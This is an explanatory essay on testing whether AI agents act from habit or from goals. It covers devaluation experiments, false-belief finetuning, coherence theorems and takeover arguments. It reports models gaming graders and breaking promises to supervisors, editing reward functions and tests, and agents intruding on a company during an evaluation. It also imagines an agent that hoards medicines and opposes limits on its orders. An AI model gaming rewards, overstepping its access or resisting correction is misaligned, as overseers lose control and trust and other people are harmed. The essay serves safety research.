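The quickest test is to state in the prompt that nobody wants tokens any more. If the agent then switches to the blue handle, it may have combined this statement with its knowledge of what the handles do, or it may have taken the statement as an order to leave the red handle alone. If it keeps pulling the red handle, it may have overlooked the statement, as models sometimes overlook a changed condition in a familiar puzzle.

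Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give two more reasons not to use the prompt to change what a model believes. The model may not believe an implausible statement in the prompt, or it may recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that a small model seldom treated a false fact in its prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions, it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt only 9% of the time. Training the model on documents about 10,000 other false facts raised this to 86%, but it still gave up false facts from the prompt more easily when challenged than facts it had learned through training.

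The researcher could instead use synthetic document finetuning to train the agent to believe that tokens are harmful. The training documents are invented articles and textbook passages that present the harm as common knowledge. If they never mention the handles, the agent has to connect two things it learned separately, as the rat does. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models adopt such beliefs mainly when the documents are consistent and reinforce the claim directly, and that the apparent credibility of the sources matters much less.

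A test that relies on a trained-in belief can mislead too. An agent may believe that tokens are harmful but not care, in which case they haven't lost their value to it. The training can also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on a single false fact this way made it worse at telling real things from invented ones.

Separately training the agent to avoid tokens is the closest equivalent to making a rat ill. The developer could offer tokens and beads on a tray and penalise the agent for taking a token. If the agent later pulls the red handle less, its pulling may depend on what the handle makes. But the penalties change the same network that controls the handles, so they could directly reduce the agent's tendency to pull the red handle, for example because it is the same colour as the tokens. The agent might also learn to avoid tokens only when they are on trays.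 It would then seem to dislike tokens, and its continued pulling would look like a habit.

### A complete design

The workshop could test for habits as follows:

1. Train the agent until it uses both handles about equally often. Save one copy at this point and another after much longer training.
2. Make three versions of each copy. Train one to believe that tokens are harmful and another that beads are. Give the third the same amount of training on an unrelated subject.
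3. Offer each version a token or a bead directly, in a setting it hasn't met before, to check that the devaluation worked.
4. Return each version to the workshop with its weights fixed. Let the items drop into a sealed box, so that the agent gets no feedback about them, and count how often it pulls each handle.
5. In separate runs, ask each version to make a token or a bead, to check that it still knows which handle makes which.

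The direct offer in step 3 has a counterpart in human research. In one of Nebe and colleagues' tasks, people earned diamonds worth 5, 10 or 100 points by giving cookies to aliens. On some trials they chose directly between diamonds, which showed whether they had learned what each diamond was worth.

The sealed box makes step 4 an extinction test. Fixed weights alone wouldn't be enough to prevent learning during the test, because a language model can also learn from the text in its context. But they do let the researcher run every check from the same starting point, so the checks can't affect the main test.

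Suppose the version that believes tokens are harmful makes 20% of its pulls on the red handle, and the version that believes beads are harmful makes 80%. The difference of 60 percentage points measures how much the choice depends on the outcomes' values. This difference wouldn't appear if the extra training had merely made both versions less active.

The two checks determine how to read the main test:

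| Takes the devalued item when offered? | Makes the requested item? | Pulls the devalued item's handle less? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The action depends on the outcome's value |
| No | Yes | No | A habit, or pursuit of something else |
| No | No | No | The agent doesn't know what the handles make, or can't use what it knows |
| No | No | Yes | The extra training weakened the action directly |
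| Yes | Yes or no | No | The devaluation failed |

The second row needs a further test. The researcher could jam the red handle and add a green button labelled "tokens". An agent that had only a habit of pulling the red handle would have no reason to press the button. An agent that pressed it would still be pursuing tokens. It might have selected them as a goal out of habit, like the woman who walks to the market after her baker has retired.

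A small drop in pulling would suggest a mixture of habit and goal-directed control. Comparing the two saved copies would show whether longer training changes the mixture, as it did in the classic animal experiments.

An agent could also pass the test without planning. It might store a prediction that the red handle makes tokens 99% of the time, then multiply this by the current value of a token. *Predictive representations* covers stored predictions of this sort. An agent that relies on them can adjust its choices at once when a token's value changes, but not when the handles' effects change. So the researcher could also tell the agent that someone has swapped the wiring of the two handles and see whether it swaps its choices.

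### The nearest published tests

At least one trained deep network has undergone a form of devaluation test. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) tested the system described earlier that combines a habitual part with a planning part. Their simulated robot learned to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit, which earned a reward of 1,000. The researchers then cut that reward to zero, left the reward at the right exit at 500, and replaced the robot's goal image of the left exit with one of the right exit.

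They ran 50 robots at each of four lengths of training and looked at the first two trials after the change. Robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training clearly shifted towards the right exit. Those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps shifted less. Some robots started towards the left exit and then turned round.

This matches the textbook account of overtraining, but the designers had built the habitual part into the robot. They also gave the robot its new goal directly, so it didn't have to work out that the left exit was now worthless, and they let it keep learning during the test. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, a simulation of animal learning, avoids learning during the test by stopping all learning after training. It then runs the test both with and without devaluation.

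Some language-model agents also have built-in habits. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, collected 571 everyday human habits and gave each agent a selection. The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of habit strength and expected contribution to its goal. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for habit and 0.3 for the goal, and a habitual action has a strength of 0.9. That action scores 0.63 even if it contributes nothing to the goal, while an action without a habit can score at most 0.3. A devaluation test of this agent would mostly measure the weights its designers chose.

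Nobody seems to have published a test with all the parts of the workshop design, either on a language model or on a network whose habits, if it has any, came only from training.

Højmark and colleagues came closest to running such a test on language models. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

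A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. If an unfinished task had triggered the promise-breaking by itself, beliefs about the grader should have made little difference. The gap also grew with more training, from 16 to 78 percentage points, whereas in the textbook pattern for habits it would shrink.

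The late version might just have responded more to documents of any kind. To check this on coding tasks, the researchers used documents to create conflicts between authorities other than a grader. The effect of these documents changed little during training, while the grader's average influence grew. But the experiment changed which action the model believed would earn approval, not how much the model valued approval. The experiment therefore tests the belief criterion for goal-directed action more than the desire criterion. Testing the desire criterion would require making the grader's approval worthless to the model.

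### Measuring effort towards a given goal

Other researchers measure how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as:

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

One can estimate a model's full-ability score, meaning the score it would get if it fully used its skills, from how well it does each part of the task separately. Suppose random choices would build a tower 15 cm high, the model's measuring skill should allow 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it achieved 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random choices.

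In the experiment, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were slightly wrong each time. They measured each block fewer times than when measuring was their only task, and many built worse towers as a result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, came closest to using their full abilities.

Everitt and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, and its performance fell. This is a crude form of devaluation, but the test had no second outcome for comparison. The message may have lowered the model's performance on every task, or the model may have interpreted it as permission to stop trying.

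High goal-directedness by this measure doesn't rule out habit, since an agent with a well-practised routine could also reach its full-ability score. Testing whether the agent pursues a useless object is more informative. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B had to cross a grid to reach a target. When a locked door blocked the way, it always collected the key. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

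The model mostly ignored the useless key, so its behaviour depended largely on what the key was for. Its detours could be a habit, but the experiment included no training in which collecting keys earned a reward. The model may have learned to associate keys with progress from its training text.

### Reversal learning

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested whether models change a choice that has stopped winning. In each of 250 trials, the model chose one of two planets and won or lost 100 gold coins. The better planet gave a win 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. Occasionally the odds changed without warning, either reversing or becoming equal. Each prompt listed all earlier choices and results, and the model had to answer with a single letter.

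All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. The table gives results for a fixed order of changes, then for a random order. The human figures come from a separate dataset and are included for reference.

| Player | Switched after a loss | Choices of the old planet in a row after a reversal | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5%, 3.8% | 19.6, 27.4 | 84, 118 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 23.5%, 21.0% | 7.2, 10.1 | 126, 136 |
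| GPT-5.2 | 24.1%, 20.9% | 7.3, 10.9 | 120, 131 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

DeepSeek clearly switched too little. Choosing at random would win about 125 times, more than DeepSeek won in either condition. It is less clear that the other two models switched too little. Choosing the better planet still loses one time in five, so staying after a single loss is often sensible. When the changes came in random order, Gemini gave up fewer expected coins than people did in the 20 trials after a change (317 compared with 354), although it switched less often.

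In a reversal test, unlike outcome devaluation, the coins keep their value and only the planet most likely to pay them changes. The player sees the result of every choice, so an agent that relies on stored values could learn to switch planets and still fail a devaluation test. A goal-directed agent could do badly in a reversal if it mistook a real change for bad luck. To turn the game into a devaluation test, the researcher could make one planet pay in gold and the other in silver, then announce that silver is worthless and stop showing the results of choices.

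### Turner's choice between reward and the task

Turner's proposed test separates reward from the task that normally earns it. The agent can either choose a higher reward without completing the task, or complete the task and forgo the higher reward. Turner's prediction would fail only if an agent chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also interfered with the reward signal itself. The agent must also have learned this behaviour from ordinary training, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so.

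The Anthropic experiment Turner cites in his favour didn't offer this choice, and his figure of 8 edits to the reward function appears too low. The 2024 paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, reports 45 edits in 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these the model also altered tests that could have exposed the change. Such editing was rare even at the higher figure, which is about 0.14% of trials.

One of Højmark and colleagues' examples is closer to Turner's choice. A user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user and tried to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model behaves this way. The model also didn't tamper with the grader. This behaviour would count against Turner's view that agents rarely aim at reward, but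 it wouldn't meet the conditions he set for being wrong.

If an agent instead completes the task for no reward, it may want the task done, or it may have a habit of finishing tasks. To tell which, the researcher would have to devalue the completed task. The researcher could train the software agent to believe that a certain program harms its users, check that it declines to install the finished program, and then see whether it still repairs the program when a test fails.

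## Are habit-like AI agents safer than coherent ones?

A software agent that repairs a harmful program only because a failing test triggers repairs has no preference about what happens to the program afterwards, so it won't object if a developer deletes the program. An agent that wants the program to run has a reason to object, but it might also notice damage that the first agent would keep causing. Which agent is safer depends partly on coherence, the degree to which an agent's choices across situations fit one stable set of preferences.

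### The case for habits

Many worries about advanced AI concern an agent that plans to bring about some outcome. Money, computers and influence would help it bring about almost any outcome, and its developer would usually prevent that outcome by switching it off or retraining it. The agent therefore has a reason to acquire resources and resist correction, whatever its goal. An agent acting from habit has no such reason, because a habit doesn't represent an outcome that the resources would help bring about.

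An agent could still have a habit of acquiring things. Langosco and colleagues' agents kept collecting keys after they had enough to open every chest. An agent rewarded in training after requesting more computing power might similarly keep requesting it. But it would probably make the same kind of request as before and not look for other sources if its requests stopped working.

Habits also depend on context, so a developer can prevent some of them by keeping the agent away from the situations that trigger them. This is less reassuring for language models, because training one on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

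Errors that serve no common aim are less likely to add up. Suppose an agent that keeps a company's accounts makes 20 mistakes of £100 each. If each mistake is equally likely to favour the company or its customers, the company will typically end up about £450 better or worse off. If the agent is trying to enrich the company, every mistake favours the company and the customers lose £2,000.

### Must capable agents be coherent?

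These advantages would be temporary if agents became coherent as they became more capable. One argument for expecting this is that a capable agent would have consistent preferences to avoid needless losses. An agent with inconsistent preferences might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. If it started with an apple, it would swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, ending up with an apple again but three pence poorer.

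The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes consistency more exact. If an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, such as not being circular, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. If an apple has a utility of 10, a banana 4 and no fruit 0, the agent prefers a 50% chance of an apple to a guaranteed banana, because the gamble has an average utility of 5 and the banana has a utility of 4.

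Rohin Shah, who led the *Goal Misgeneralization* study, argued in 2018 that theorems like this don't imply goal-directed behaviour. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives the agent 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy then earns the highest possible utility at every step. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes a utility function, and so does a rat that presses a lever whatever the lever produces. So we can't infer that an agent has a goal just because it maximizes some utility function.

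*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, found Shah broadly correct in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), though he later doubted the two definitions he used there. *There are no coherence theorems* raises a separate objection, that the theorems people usually cite don't show that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid needless losses. For example, an agent with no preference between some options can avoid such losses by never accepting anything worse than what it has already given up.

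Defenders of the original argument reply that training matters more than the theorems. A utility function can favour twitching or going round in circles, but developers score results, so an agent that wastes its steps tends to get less reward. Consistency also matters more on long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance at each step of falling into an old routine and abandoning the task. It completes 98% of one-step tasks but only 36% of 50-step tasks. Reducing the chance to 0.1% raises these figures to 99.9% and 95%, so training rewards the improvement much more on long tasks than on short ones.

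Shah also thinks developers are likely to build goal-directed agents, but he bases this on how people build AI, not on a theorem. Grace (2021) argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the coherence arguments do provide some pressure towards goals. An agent that cares about outcomes even slightly can notice that its inconsistency leads to outcomes it likes less, and try to correct it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also finds some pressure towards coherence, if the agent is at least minimally goal-directed to begin with. An agent made only of habits would have no such reason to change itself, so any pressure would have to come from its training or from competition with other agents.

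One mathematical result supports the claim about training. In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2026) study agents made by using a predictive model to generate actions that fit a chosen goal. They prove that further reinforcement learning on the model's own actions makes it less incoherent and increases its reward. But they use "incoherence" to mean a particular flaw in such agents, so the proof doesn't show that training gives an agent one set of preferences for every situation.

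*Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that developers are training agents to be consistent and flexible within a task, but doubts that this gives them goals that last from one task to the next. An agent might make sure that one user gets to a meeting next Thursday, then investigate a scientific question for another. Both tasks involve planning ahead, but the agent could take each goal from its instructions and drop it when the task ends. Such an agent would be far more flexible than a collection of habits, but would have no lasting goal to gather resources for.

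An AI agent can do serious harm even if its aim lasts for only one task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. This looks more like sustained pursuit of a goal than a triggered routine.

### A harmful habit and a slightly wrong goal

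Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order medicines. During training, the hospital used 100 boxes of one drug each week, and the agent earned high scores for ordering 400 boxes whenever the stock fell below 100. Doctors then switch to a better drug. The old boxes sit on the shelf until they expire and staff throw them away. The stock falls below 100, so the agent orders another 400 boxes at £10 each, and it does the same whenever a batch expires.

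Telling the agent that nobody prescribes the drug any more may not help, just as telling vision models to rely only on the image barely improved their counting. But each mistaken order costs £4,000, and somebody will probably notice the unwanted boxes. The pharmacist can stop the orders by removing the drug from the supplier's list, because the agent won't look for another supplier.

A second agent plans its orders so that the hospital never runs out of any medicine its doctors prescribe. The developers wanted patients to get the medicines they need, which is almost the same goal. When this agent reads that the doctors have switched drugs, it immediately stops ordering the old one.

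A few months later there is a shortage of an antibiotic. Five hospitals in the region each need 600 boxes, and the suppliers have 3,000. The second agent buys 1,500 to be safe, so the other four hospitals are 900 boxes short. It may understand this, but its goal concerns only its own hospital. If the pharmacist proposes a limit on orders, the agent has a reason to oppose it, because a limit would make running out more likely. The first agent would have placed its usual order for 400 boxes, which might have left its own patients short but would have left much more for patients at the other hospitals.

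### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model saw two outcomes at a time and answered "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, to estimate how often the model chose each outcome.

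They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is:

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model prefers x with probability Φ(1), or 0.84. The better these averages and variances predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

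More capable models were more coherent. In the largest ones, less than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle like the one with the apples, bananas and cherries. A model choosing at random would produce them 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

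Some of the preferences were unintended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this aversion doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

These results are better evidence of a consistent ranking than of a goal. A language model has learned from many human statements about what is good and bad, so it could rank outcomes consistently without acting to bring any of them about. Even the question about the painting only asked the model to name a choice. Habits could also produce a consistent ranking, as they might have in Brown and Young's maze agents.

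The method can also hide incoherence. A model that always answered "A" would appear to choose each outcome half the time, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. They would record it as indifferent, although it had chosen every answer by position.

### Are errors on hard tasks systematic or scattered?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models fail in the same way each time, as an agent with a wrong goal might, or in a different way each time. They ran each model on the same task about 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

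error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two agents each write a program many times, and each program has to pass ten tests. The first agent's programs always pass the same five tests and fail the other five. The second agent's programs pass each test half the time. Both agents have an average error of 0.5. All of the first agent's error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second agent's bias² and variance are both 0.25, so its incoherence is 0.5.

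Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, real software problems and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same science questions and software problems. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

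The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, their errors were somewhat more scattered, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

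They conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. However, their measure of incoherence can rise when an agent gets safer. If an agent passes a single test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is p. An agent that improves from passing 10% of the time to 90% becomes nine times as incoherent, even though it fails far less often and its variance stays at 0.09. This can't easily explain the difference between short and long attempts, since their accuracy was similar, but it complicates comparisons between models of different ability.

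An agent can also show bias without having a goal. The agent that orders unwanted drugs, for example, makes the same mistake every time, so its error is pure bias. And an agent with a wrong goal could produce a lot of variance if it reached the goal in a different way on each run. The study is therefore evidence about how consistent errors are, not about whether they come from habits or goals.

The choice of tasks also matters. Most had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe developers had not rewarded the models for the wrong thing in any important way. They worry that when developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve. The second hospital agent would be an example.

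The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many one-letter answers, which removes much of the kind of variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. A model could rank outcomes consistently on average and still act inconsistently during a long task. Both studies also used models that developers have since replaced with much more capable ones.

### Could reflection turn habits into goals?

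An agent that starts with scattered values may later unify them. Ngo has argued that when an agent reflects on several narrow values, it may come to see them as examples of a more general one, and then act on the general one. People seem to do this. A child learns not to lie to her parents or cheat at games, and as an adult she decides that she values honesty, so she also reports her income truthfully on her tax return.

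The first hospital agent might have separate tendencies to reorder insulin, keep spare blood and buy masks before winter. If it reflected on these, it might conclude that they all serve the goal of never running out of anything. That goal is simpler than a list of rules and would help the agent handle supplies it had never ordered. But the goal of making sure patients get what they need would explain the same tendencies, and the tendencies don't determine which goal the agent adopts. Reflection could therefore turn the first agent into something like the second.

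It is unclear how often this would happen. A plain habit doesn't represent a purpose, so an agent reflecting on it would have to guess one from its own behaviour. If the agent's weights are fixed, its conclusion would last only as long as its current text, unless it keeps notes or developers train it on its reasoning. Shards, the context-activated influences described earlier, would give an agent more to reflect on because some of them represent outcomes.

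An agent could also reduce conflicts between its values without merging them, as someone who cares about both her work and her children might plan her week better. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes the related point that an agent may have some reason to protect a temporary goal and still let it go. Similarly, someone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but she won't do it if her other values count more strongly against it.

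Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory, proposed in 2023, contradicts Ngo's argument by predicting that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. This is weak evidence, since a worm may seem coherent only because it does so few things.

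### Likelihood, severity and ease of correction

Habit-like agents probably fail more often than coherent ones when circumstances change, because they don't adjust. Suppose a change makes the first hospital agent fail 20% of the time, at a cost of £4,000 per failure, and the second 1% of the time, at a cost of £500,000 per failure. The expected cost is £800 for the first agent and £5,000 for the second. The second agent is more dangerous overall because its ability to plan lets it cause much larger effects.

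How much harm a habit does depends mostly on what the agent controls. An agent acting from habit can do great damage without a plan if one of its ordinary actions is dangerous. For example, if the first agent ran a water-treatment plant, where the same kind of mistake cost £100,000, its expected cost would be £20,000, four times the second agent's.

Copies of a rigid agent can also fail together. If 1,000 hospitals use such an agent and each copy fails independently on 1% of days, about ten fail on a typical day. If a national change instead triggers the habit in every copy on 1% of days, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 fail at once. Buying agents from different developers may not help much, because Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable. Coherent agents could also share a wrong goal, and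 Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities. But coherent agents could respond on learning that others were failing, if the failures mattered to their goal.

New information can quickly change how a coherent agent pursues its goal, but telling the agent that its goal is wrong gives it no reason to drop the goal unless it already cares what its developers want. Retraining may not completely remove the goal either, since Brown and Young's maze agents still favoured the features of their first goal after training on a second. New information may not change a habit, but developers can block the action or remove its trigger without the agent trying to stop them. They have to notice the failure first, which is easier with 400 unwanted boxes than with a single harmful action.

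Scattered errors are easier to reduce than either a bad habit or a wrong goal. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, averaging ten answers reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.13. The 0.1 from bias could come from a habit or a goal, and more averaging won't remove it. An agent also can't average ten attempts at something it can do only once, such as deleting a hospital's records.
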